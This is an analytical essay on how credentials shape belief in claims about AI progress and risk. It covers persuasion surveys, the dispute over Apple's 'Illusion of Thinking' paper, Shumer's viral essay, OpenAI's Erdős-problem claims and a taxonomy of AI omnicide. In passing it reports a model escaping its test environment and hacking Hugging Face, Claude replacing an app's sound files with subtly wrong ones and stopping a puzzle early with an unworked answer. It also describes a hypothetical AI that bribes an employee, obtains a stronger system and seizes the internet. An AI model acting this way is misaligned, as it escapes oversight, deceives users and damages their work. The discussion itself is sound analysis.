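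There are simpler explanations. The experts included executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommend AI products, so their profiles may have reminded participants that AI has uses. Each profile also seems to have kept its own two posts throughout the experiment. If so, experts and non-experts had different posts, and the small gap may be due to what the posts said. Participants were never asked whether they believed the criticism, so the study is weak evidence on whether an expert's standing makes a claim more convincing.

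### When expert opinion lowered estimates of extinction risk

In 2024 two people who had written up arguments about AI risk for the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in what they described as a small and scrappy survey. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

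The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, and people who read it tended to lower their estimates. They may have been deferring to the experts, because a reader of the results noticed that the text gave the experts' own estimate as around 5%. The median estimate across the survey was 11% and the average was 24%, so most people started above the experts. Someone who starts at 24% and moves down to 15% after learning the experts' figure is moving toward their view.

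This is often called an anchoring effect, which in psychology means that a number pulls people's estimates towards it even when they know it is arbitrary. If that happened here, 5% from a roulette wheel would have had the same effect as 5% from experts. Deference to experts and anchoring both predict that people who started below 5% would raise their estimates. An experiment could separate the two by attributing the 5% to experts for some readers and to a random stranger for others.

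The result may also be due to chance. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each one. At the overall rates, about nine of them would have raised their estimate and seven would have lowered it, so two or three different answers could move an argument several places in the ranking. The estimates, and how often they changed, also depended on whether people typed their answer, used a slider or chose a range.

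One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk. This is another reason not to treat ratings of an argument as a measure of belief.

Telling people that experts agree may persuade them more than giving them a number. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research indirectly, by raising people's estimates of how much scientists agree. An indirect effect of this kind is weaker evidence than a direct one, because something else could make people both see agreement and support research. In a climate experiment across 27 countries, a consensus message greatly improved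 people's knowledge of what scientists think but only slightly changed their own beliefs. There is no comparable consensus on how soon AI will match human abilities.

AI researchers may also have less authority with the public than other scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that American adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025 viewed them less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. That concern could make people less receptive to an AI researcher's reassurances but no less receptive to a warning about those consequences.

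### A talk at Harvard

Real audiences hear a speaker and an argument together. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys from before and after the event, with matched responses for 89 of the roughly 180 people there.

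The average estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. Among the 15 who said they had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, which sounds like overwhelming evidence that the event worked. The figure compares two hypotheses about the 35 people whose answers changed. On one, each was equally likely to go up or down. On the other, the chance of going up was 29/35, the value that fits the data best:

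$$\frac{(29/35)^{29}\,(6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}} \approx 3{,}700.$$

The ratio therefore favours the second hypothesis as strongly as the data allow. More importantly, it measures only the direction of the changes, not their cause.

The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effects of the speaker, the argument and the audience. Soares' reputation may have persuaded people, but so may his argument, which a graduate student could have made equally well. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, and their median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. After an hour on the subject, they may have felt expected to give a higher answer. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them.

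The pattern by familiarity is also less reliable because the organisers asked people about their familiarity only afterwards. Someone who had just changed their mind may have been more inclined to say that they had known little before. To isolate the speaker's effect, the organisers could have randomly assigned people to hear a script from Soares, the same script from someone they had never heard of, or an unrelated talk.

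Two other studies changed the messenger and the message together. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly gave AI researchers and graduate students one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Readers liked Russell's text best, but no text had a clear effect on their beliefs. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

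The other study, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), used focus groups of American conservatives and liberals, who reacted to scripts about AI risk as they listened. It reports that in July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which persuaded people much more. A real event plausibly convinces people better than a famous person's prediction, but the date and other parts of the script also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

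### The experiment nobody seems to have run

To measure how much an expert's name changes belief in a claim about AI progress, researchers would need to show people the same claim and vary only the name attached to it. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study could randomly assign people to five groups and attribute the same timeline claim to a laureate such as Hinton, a lab head such as Altman, a critic such as Marcus, an unknown researcher, or no one.

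The study would not need to be expensive. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group, which comes to 1,970 for five groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. In their data, that was about 11 points on a scale from −100 to 100. If a name has half that effect, the study would need four times as many people, or nearly 8,000.

Choosing the claim would be harder, because researchers should not attribute to Marcus a forecast he would reject, and well-informed participants might notice if they did. A prediction of fast progress also means something different depending on who makes it. Goldman's advice about interests gives readers a reason to discount it when it comes from a laboratory chief, but from a well-known sceptic it would be a concession. A fair test would therefore include a claim about AI's limits as well, and use only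 statements that all the named speakers have accepted in public.

The researchers would also have to ask participants whether they recognised the name. If participants first saw only a headline and could choose whether to open the article, the same experiment could measure how much a name helps a claim get read.

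## A claim about limits that spread: Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Without that experiment, the best evidence on how a famous source helps a claim about AI progress comes from particular episodes. One of the best documented began in June 2025, when six Apple researchers posted *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used logic puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Accuracy collapsed once a puzzle grew past a certain size, and the researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This claim about the limits of a whole kind of AI soon reached the *Guardian*.

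### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions in training. They instead used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder by adding pieces, with a program checking every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces must swap sides along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

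"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. It paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on against the same model with reasoning off, and DeepSeek's R1 against V3. The researchers also ran some of the tests on OpenAI's o3-mini. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. One illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

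On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on the largest ones both kinds scored at or near zero. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. After that they wrote less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. This drop was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

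Two other results surprised the researchers. Models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the algorithm for solving it. Failure also did not depend only on the number of moves. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11, and went wrong around the fourth move.

### Why the length of the answer matters

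To move a tower of $n$ disks, a player has to move the top $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so } M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table uses ten tokens per move, an estimate from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a rebuttal that Lawsen later described as a joke. The last column shows how often a model would write a perfect list if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

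| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

The list of moves for 13 disks does not fit into 64,000 tokens, so no model with that limit could have passed at that size, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped towers of more than 12 disks from the paper. Even 12 disks may have been too many, because the prompt required models to include the complete list of moves when they explored a solution in their working. Writing the list once there and once in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens.

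But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Listing the 255 moves for eight disks takes only 4% of the allowance, so the limit cannot explain why the collapse began there.

Occasional slips could explain part of the drop. With the 99.9% accuracy in the table, a model would solve eight disks about three times in four and 12 disks about one time in 60. Plotted against the number of disks, this would look like a collapse, even though the model was equally reliable at every move. But the real drop was steeper. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus reads Apple's chart as showing that Claude solved seven disks less than 80% of the time and eight almost never. If the figure for seven was close to 80%, a constant error rate would give about 64% for eight, so something other than the number of moves must have changed.

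Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its output turned off, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Randomness is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Accumulating mistakes could still be, because even the move that a model rates most likely can be wrong.

### From Apple to the Guardian

TechYes' *Apple's new research paper says AI reasoning isn't all it's cracked up to be* pointed out that the paper came out just before Apple's annual developer conference. The timing gave reporters a reason to write about it and critics a reason to suspect it. Fudzilla's *Apple's AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) remarked that the paper appeared while Apple was having to explain why it had no working AI product. Apple's name could therefore count as a credential or, under Goldman's advice about interests, as a reason for doubt.

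On X, the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe jokingly used Marcus's name as a verb for what Apple had done to language models. Marcus opened *A knockout blow for LLMs?* with the joke, and more than 150,000 people read the essay, a record for Marcus's newsletter. The *Guardian* published an adaptation, and *Communications of the ACM* ran the essay for computer scientists as *A knockout blow for LLMs*. The Apple paper cites Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, and one of its two lead authors, Iman Mirzadeh, had explained its argument to Marcus in a private message, so Marcus was not a detached judge of it.

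The *Guardian* headline described the puzzles as ones a child can do. According to Marcus, a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice. But a child with a wooden toy can see the pegs and correct mistakes, while the models had to write out every move, sometimes thousands of them, without an error. Marcus acknowledges in his essay that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

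The programmer Simon Willison thought that the title had attracted people who already considered language models overhyped, and that the paper got far more attention than it deserved. He still helped spread the debate by linking, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), to a second essay by Marcus that answered the paper's critics. The technology blog Daring Fireball then shared Willison's post in a 2025 post of the same title. On Hacker News, spwestwood's submission of *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* received 343 points.

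### Marcus's answers to seven objections

In that second essay, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus rejects all seven objections, though he finds some truth in most of them. Two have little to do with whether the paper was right. Some critics dismissed it because its first author, Parshin Shojaee, was an intern. Marcus rightly calls this a personal attack, but he replies partly by appealing to credentials himself, including four authors' doctorates and Samy Bengio's eminence. Others said the results were old news. Marcus agrees, and says the real news is that people have started to pay attention.

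Marcus concedes that Shojaee and colleagues should have addressed output limits, but replies that models failed at eight disks, where the answer was short enough to fit. The arithmetic supports this reply, since eight disks can be solved in 255 moves.

Marcus is less convincing on the objection that people make mistakes on such puzzles too. He replies that we build machines to do what we can't, and that an artificial general intelligence should be at least as reliable as a calculator. That may be a sensible standard for a product, but whether the models can reason is a different question. If a person who reasons well would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 written moves, a mistake is poor evidence that a model cannot reason.

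Mirzadeh gave Marcus a better answer, that models failed even when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it. Critics replied that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so giving it to them changed nothing. Shojaee and colleagues then ran the same test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a search that tries possible moves in turn and backs up at dead ends. Following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself, so the new test does not show that models fail at carrying out a known series of moves.

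Marcus responds to the objection that bigger models might do better by saying that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that succeeds with six disks may fail with eight, so success on easy cases can mislead its users. This is good practical advice, but it gives little support to the claim of a fundamental barrier, because if a larger model can solve the puzzle with more disks, the collapse shows what particular models could do in early 2025.

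Models could also solve some of the puzzles by writing a program. Marcus welcomes this as a win for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or code, but says Apple was testing what models could do unaided. He compares a model that writes code to a student who wants to use software in a mathematics exam, and Shojaee and colleagues make nearly the same comparison in their revised paper. The comparison is a fair defence of their experiment, but it doesn't explain why anyone judging AI as a whole should ignore tools that ordinary chatbots already had. A language model that solved large puzzles without code would be the best test of Marcus's own view.

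The last objection is that the paper used only four puzzles, at least one of them flawed. Marcus answers that dozens of other papers support the same conclusion, and cites a Salesforce study in which models scored 35% on tasks requiring several turns of conversation. Agreement between studies with different weaknesses is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 were unreliable, but weaker evidence of one underlying barrier, because a model can fail at handling customer records and at moving disks for unrelated reasons.

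### Impossible crossings and models that stop

More embarrassingly, some River Crossing puzzles were impossible as Apple's paper described them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule: a boat with $k$ seats can carry $N$ pairs across only if $k$ is at least 4 or $N$ is at most $2k-1$. A three-seat boat can therefore carry at most five pairs, but Apple's paper described a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, including those with six or more pairs.

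It is unclear whether the models faced impossible puzzles. A reader noticed that the appendix mentioned a three-seat boat only for puzzles with up to five pairs, so the researchers may have used a larger boat for larger puzzles. The revised paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs without specifying the boat size used in them. Either way, the objection reveals careless work but doesn't explain the collapse, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward.

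Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reran part of the Tower of Hanoi experiment and read the models' output. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, he reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without working through them. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, whom Dubach quotes in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, also found that models often declined to start when a puzzle needed hundreds of steps. This would explain why the models wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles without assuming a fundamental limit.

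Chan calls this behaviour good judgment, which is true of offering the algorithm but not of adding a wrong list. The behaviour also begins at nine disks, but Claude was already failing at eight.

Chan objects more broadly to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving equations, and mathematicians rely heavily on intuition, so it is more useful to ask how far a system's learned shortcuts carry over to new problems. Apple's paper does none of the three things Chan would want from an argument for a fundamental limit: rest on a proof or a strong empirical trend, account for what models already do well, such as programming, and explain why further research would not remove the limit.

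Chan also found some evidence that supports Apple's doubts about generalization. Models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of referring to actors and agents. The logic is the same, so the models were probably relying partly on remembered solutions. This supports Apple's doubts more directly than the results on Tower of Hanoi with many disks do.

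Chan thought the paper was sloppy but no worse than an average conference submission, and put more of the blame on the people who had hyped it. One reader replied that most people would never see Chan's post, which was on the specialist forum LessWrong.

### A joke that passed as a rebuttal

A much shorter rebuttal spread further. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* on arXiv within days of Apple's paper. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of it. The first version listed the model as an author, "C. Opus", but Lawsen later removed the name to comply with arXiv's rules.

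The first version's main argument was that models ran out of tokens at the very sizes where they failed. It assumed that a model would rewrite its entire list after every move. For $M$ moves at ten tokens each, that takes

$$10(1 + 2 + \cdots + M) = 5M(M+1)$$

tokens, or about 81,000 for seven disks, which seemed to explain the collapse neatly. But readers pointed out that models normally write the list only once, which raises the limit to 12 or 13 disks. The corrected version accepts this and acknowledges that most models failed well below the limit. It keeps its conclusion anyway, now on the ground that models choose to stop early.

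The comment had other mistakes. Its first version gave five tokens per move in the text but used ten in the formulas. According to the comment, models scored zero for correctly recognizing impossible crossings, but it doesn't show that any model recognized one. Its reference list gives Apple's paper the arXiv number of DeepSeek's paper on R1.

Some of its points were sound. If the boat had three seats, the crossings with six or more pairs were impossible. Lawsen also quotes Apple's Blocks World prompt as asking for the shortest solution, although the checking program accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, and the prompt in Apple's revised version does not ask for it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. There were few trials, and since the program is a textbook exercise,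 the results show that the models knew the algorithm but not that they could carry it out or devise one for an unfamiliar puzzle.

Lawsen had meant the comment as obvious satire. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen recalling that a researcher said conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. The comment looked like a paper, its title implied a complete reversal, and it contained a flaw that readers could check. It also appealed to people tired of hearing that Apple had discredited language models. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Lawsen found its success "kind of scary".

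As the comment spread, people gave its author better credentials. Kellogg called Lawsen a non-researcher, but Fudzilla reported that "a top boffin" had found Apple's paper faulty. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025) listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as a co-author, but noted that the name might refer to the company's model. Five months later, Shin's journal club notes, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the comment to Anthropic researchers. Shin added a correction six days after posting them.

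Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, emphasized the revelation and called the comment "an error-ridden joke". That description is accurate, but it does not make all of the comment's objections wrong, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the disputed crossings from their paper. They also softened a description of accuracy from "collapsing to zero" to "near-zero".

### Later tests and the claim of vindication

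*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, a follow-up from October 2025, used only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size. Its researchers gave models 30,000 tokens and no answer was cut off, so running out of tokens was not the main problem. This result agrees with Marcus's reply about eight disks.

In April 2026, Marcus went further in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* and declared Apple's paper vindicated. His new evidence was *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of controlling a robot. One used vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The other was a hybrid of neural networks and a symbolic planner. On a Tower of Hanoi with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best vision-language-action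 model 34%. On a four-block version that none of the systems had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for the other models, and used about 1% as much energy, according to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*.

The hybrid did well, but its results have little bearing on Apple's paper. Three blocks need seven moves and four need 15, while Claude had almost always solved the 31-move version in text. The robot models failed at sizes that were easy for the reasoning models Apple tested, and they also had to see and handle objects. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this purpose, and he describes the models it beat as a newer variant of language models that is popular in robotics. He still counts the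 result as a conceptual replication of Apple's. The essay doesn't mention that Apple had withdrawn some of its original puzzles.

*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) is somewhat better evidence for Marcus. It used a model to describe images in symbols and a conventional search program to find the moves. This hybrid beat direct planning by vision-language models by a wide margin on both the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World. The model in the hybrid was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, chosen partly because it was cheap, so the result does not show how the strongest models would do.

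*Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, learned from as few as 30 training examples to perfectly solve Blocks World problems with more than 30 blocks. On the Tower of Hanoi, their success rate ranged from 100% down to 33%, depending on how much of the data the researchers held back. Because these networks were trained for planning, the results show what the architecture can learn but don't show what a public chatbot can do.

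No published study seems to have given Apple's four puzzles to the leading models of late 2026. The test would cost little, and it should include versions with and without code, since Marcus (2026) wrote on X in May that AI laboratories' growing use of such tools was "absolute vindication". Until someone runs it, the narrow finding applies only to the models Apple tested, which could not reliably write out a few hundred moves unaided. The original mathematics that AI models produced later in 2026 contradicts the broad claim, because it took reasoning well beyond familiar examples, whether or not the same models can list 1,023 moves without a mistake.

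### Why this paper and not an earlier one

Apple's researchers were not the first to find this weakness. Marcus says Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was perhaps the first to show it in a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. Shojaee and colleagues cite that work. Yet in June 2025 Marcus was delighted that people were "finally" paying attention. Much of the claim was already public, so its substance can't fully explain the attention.

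Apple's name is an obvious possible reason its paper got more attention, but the two papers also differed in other ways. Kambhampati's group had called theirs a preliminary evaluation and put the name of a specialist benchmark in the title, while Apple's title could serve as a headline. Apple's researchers tested more models on puzzles that readers could try at home, and their paper appeared when reporters were already writing about the company. Marcus then brought it a large audience. Any one of these might have been enough, or it may have taken several together.

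The case is also well documented because the paper spread, so it is a poor guide to how often a famous name is enough to get a paper noticed. Large companies post many papers that few people outside the field hear about. Estimating the effect of the name would require collecting every paper on the limits of reasoning models from the same months, including those that got little attention, and comparing the ones from famous institutions with similar ones from elsewhere.

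## Claims of fast progress that spread, with and without credentials

Apple's paper made a claim about the limits of AI and had a famous company's name on it. Claims that AI is advancing quickly, or dangerously quickly, have spread at least as widely. They have come from people ranging from a startup founder with a disputed record to a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

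| Claim | Who spoke | Who amplified it | Who objected | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon do most office work (February 2026) | Matt Shumer, a startup founder | X users and *Fortune* | Marcus and several writers in *Fortune* | Right about the direction, too strong on reliability |
| GPT-5 solved ten open problems (October 2025) | OpenAI staff | Colleagues, then rivals who mocked it | The mathematician who lists the problems | False, because the solutions were already in print |
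| A new model solved or advanced 372 problems (October 2026) | OpenAI | News outlets | Mathematicians worried about their field | OpenAI withdrew 3 of 722 manuscripts |
| AI could kill everyone in several ways (July 2025) | A future Fields medallist and an AI safety researcher | Reporters and bloggers, after the medal | A blogger who thought the medal irrelevant | The essay gives no probabilities to check |
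| AI companies are gambling with people's lives (September 2026) | Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic | Senior colleagues, reporters and politicians | Writers who doubted the forecast or its usefulness | Anthropic's chief executive mostly agreed, but the danger is still a forecast |

### A startup founder's essay

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing tool company OthersideAI, posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X, "Something Big Is Happening". He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to a virus spreading overseas. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, reported more than 55 million views in 24 hours, and Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, gave a figure of 80 million. Far fewer people will have read it, because X counts a view whenever a post appears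 on someone's screen.

The main evidence in the essay is Shumer's own work. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version that *Fortune* printed, Shumer (2026) describes telling an AI what app to build, leaving for four hours and returning to software that is "usually perfect". He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and most other people who work at a screen to have the same experience within one to five years. Because he has little standing of his own, he relies on that of others. He cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that period, and the impressions of an unnamed managing partner at a large law firm.

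*Fortune* brought the essay to a second audience within a day. According to om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, the magazine's editor-in-chief welcomed it, while its AI reporter, whom Shumer had approached before publishing, was glad not to have read a draft. Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, then argued that it rested on flawed assumptions. *Fortune* both promoted the essay and published rebuttals, and each rebuttal made more people aware of it.

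*About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". Marcus complained that the essay gave no data to show that AI could write complex apps without errors. The longer version did cite METR's time horizons, but Marcus pointed out that it didn't mention that they are based on a 50% success rate. *Fortune* cut the passage on METR. Marcus's complaint is fair, since one person's satisfaction with his own apps is a very small sample. But much of the evidence on the other side was also anecdotal, such as a journalist's account of Claude deleting an app's sound files and replacing them with subtly wrong ones. Marcus also conceded that coding systems had recently improved.

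Shumer's record made the dispute more personal. In 2024 he announced Reflection 70B as the best open-source model in the world. Independent researchers could not reproduce its results, and it appeared to be a wrapper around Anthropic's Claude, according to om.co. Shumer apologised and said he "got ahead of himself". Much of his essay is testimony about work at his own desk, which readers could not check, so his earlier exaggeration about an AI system is a good reason to doubt that testimony. It does not make his arguments wrong, and it is no reason to doubt METR's measurements, which do not depend on him. Nahman read the essay in bed with a tightening chest before learning about Reflection 70B, and many people who saw the essay on X probably never learned about the model.

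Other objections had less to do with whether Shumer was right. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes a complaint that the essay was "AI-generated word salad", while a friend of Marcus's asked why Shumer had not let AI write it. Chilson and Frazier (2026) borrow Shumer's title for their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*. They accept that AI does complex work at record speed, but object that comparing it to a pandemic frightens people and encourages lawmakers to restrict it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Shumer's forecast is wrong.

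Ten months later, some of Shumer's claims have been settled. He was right that AI had not hit a wall, as METR's November update confirmed. He also expected February's models to be obsolete within a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models he recommended, have since released much stronger ones.

Shumer's rule of thumb for readers has held up less well. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" at a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Those six months ended in August, but the models Epoch AI tested in November still fell short of its standard for employees. Shumer also treated made-up answers as a fault of chatbots from 2023 and early 2024, but GPT-6.2 Astra still often guesses when it does not know an answer.

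The forecast about jobs covers several more years. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Shumer's nearer-term prediction was that the capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026. He gave no way to measure this, so he and Marcus could disagree about whether the prediction came true even if they looked at the same evidence.

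### OpenAI and the open problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left unsolved, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His website listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and rivals spread the correction by mocking the claim.

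A colleague of Weil's had earlier described the problems as "listed as open", and the claim became false when Weil dropped "listed". METR's chart similarly loses its qualifiers before it reaches a minister. Weil's job at a leading laboratory made the post seem worth repeating. Bloom had a much narrower kind of authority, but he could correct the post because he knew what "open" meant on his own website.

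Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but it is not what Weil had claimed. Still, the false report did not show that AI was unable to solve open problems. Within months, GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196. Jared Lichtman, a specialist in that area, judged the proof worthy of "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians widely considered that result good enough for their top journals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

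A year after Weil's post, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, which solved or advanced about 9% of the problems the model had tried. OpenAI withdrew three of them, and the rest held up. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin criticised the mass release because it could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. This differs from Bloom's earlier objection that the results were not new, because Duminil-Copin's worry makes sense only if the manuscripts contain new results.

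The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. The code is in Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify every step. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whether a Fields medallist, a schoolchild or a language model wrote it. In Goldman's terms, outsiders can run a program to check a proof that only specialists could once judge.

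Some results need even less machinery. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in a tweet that the company's model Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts. The conjecture concerns functions $F$ that take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ others by means of polynomials. It holds that if the determinant of the matrix of $F$'s partial derivatives is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial function reverses $F$. To confirm a counterexample, a reader has to check only that

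$$\det\left(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\right) = c \neq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad F(a) = F(b) \text{ for some } a \neq b.$$

If two inputs give the same output, the function has no inverse. Mathematicians had been unable to find such an $F$ since 1939, but a computer can do the algebra to check one, so nobody had to trust Alpöge or Anthropic.

Machine-checked proofs still require human judgment. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced claim, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. The check also doesn't establish whether a result is new. Weil's post would have been false even if all ten of GPT-5's solutions had come with flawless Lean proofs.

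A correct proof can still go unread. OpenAI's name ensured that newspapers covered the October release, but mathematicians still had to choose which of the 722 manuscripts to open. A stranger with a machine-checked proof of a famous conjecture could convince anyone who ran the checking program, but would first have to persuade someone to run it. Machine checking therefore removes most of the need for credentials in judging whether a proof is correct, but does much less to help people choose which proofs to look at without them. It also works only for mathematics and some software, not for claims such as forecasts about office jobs.

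### A Fields medallist's essay

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), an essay posted on arXiv in July 2025, describes ways AI could cause the death of all or almost all humans. A year later Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, which is awarded every four years to outstanding mathematicians under 40. Andrew Critch, a friend of his from maths camp, runs an AI company and wrote an earlier taxonomy of AI risks with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023.

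The essay sorts the possibilities by whether anyone intends the killing and, if so, whether it is a large institution such as an army or a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. In one of its illustrative stories, companies start selling artificial general intelligence by late 2026, and a strong taboo stops such systems from affecting people who have not consented. Narrower systems face no such limits, and one that runs a social media service has a robot deliver a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, obtains a copy of the more capable system and takes over the internet. A war follows, and the machines eventually use the surviving humans as raw material. Critch and Tsimerman present these events as possible but avoidable, and give neither probabilities nor detailed remedies.

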